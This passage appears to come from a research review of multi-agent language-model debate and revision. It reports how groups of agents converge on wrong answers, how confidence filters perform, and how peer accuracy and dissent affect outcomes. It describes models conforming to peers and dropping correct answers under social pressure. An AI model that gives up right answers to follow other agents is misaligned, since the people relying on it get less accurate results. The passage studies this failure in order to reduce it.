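When agents revise repeatedly, their mistakes can spread. Hu ran groups of 6 to 24 agents through three rounds of revision. On misconception questions, groups that started mostly right ended with the right answer in 71% to 100% of cases, depending on the run, while groups that started mostly wrong reached it in 0% to 32%. On 25% to 55% of the hard questions, the group settled confidently on a wrong answer.

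A simple calculation predicts roughly how many agents must start with the right answer for the group to adopt it. Suppose a share p of the agents start with the right answer, and 61% of the wrong agents, the average that Hu measured, share the same mistake. If everyone adopts the most popular answer, the right one wins when p > 0.61 × (1 − p), or when p exceeds 38%. Hu's formula also weights agents by confidence, but this lowers the threshold only to 37%. In the actual groups, showing or hiding the peers' confidence made no difference, so the groups seem to have behaved much like a vote.

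In a simulation, Hu added a filter to groups where wrong agents outnumbered right ones by at least four to one. Without the filter, all of these groups settled on a wrong answer. With a filter that had an AUROC of 0.64, 98% still did, and at 0.89 the share fell to 41%. Preventing nearly all of these wrong outcomes required an AUROC of about 0.96.

Discussion may add little to accuracy even when it does not reduce it. Across all 4,900 questions that Hao and colleagues used, a majority vote of five GPT-4o agents was right 77.35% of the time after each agent had reconsidered alone. The vote was equally accurate when the agents had read one another's reasoning, but this process used 57% more tokens. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the reasoning corrected 107 group answers and made another 107 wrong.

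### Adding information before the revision

If the available signals can't identify the right answer, the system needs new information. Hu recommends an independent check, such as solving the problem again from scratch, calling a tool or retrieving evidence. The study's argument supports this recommendation, but the study didn't test such a check, so it doesn't show how much one would help.

More accurate peers also provide information. Hao and colleagues took GPT-4o agents that had answered incorrectly and showed them answers from a constructed set of four peers. The agents' accuracy afterwards was 14.0% when one peer was right and 61.2% when two were.

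Hu recommends peers whose errors are less correlated, because a unanimous wrong panel caused about 2.2 times as much harmful revision as one whose members disagreed. This comparison shows that disagreement among peers protects right answers, but it doesn't show that a developer can get useful disagreement by mixing models. Less accurate peers can outvote a better one even if their mistakes differ. When Hu combined three different models, the group was right on 60% to 66% of misconception questions, while its best member alone was right on 71% to 77%.

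Zhu and colleagues found that adding one participant who gave a different wrong answer made the more susceptible models conform less. For factual questions, they tested only answers that were right at first, so they did not test whether this dissent might also keep models from correcting wrong answers.

Hu finally suggests having the model state in advance what would justify changing its answer. In a preliminary test on Qwen2.5 7B, about 37% of 76 harmful revisions broke the rule the model had stated. A developer would need the same figure for beneficial revisions before using the rule to filter revisions, but Hu does not report it.

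Confidence can still help a developer decide which revisions to verify. In the earlier example of 100 new errors and 100 corrections, with an AUROC of 0.75, a developer who verifies the half of the revisions with the highest initial confidence will check 68 of the new errors, compared with about 50 in a random half. A reliable verifier would reverse those 68 and keep all 100 corrections, for a net gain of 68 right answers instead of the 36 from using confidence alone.
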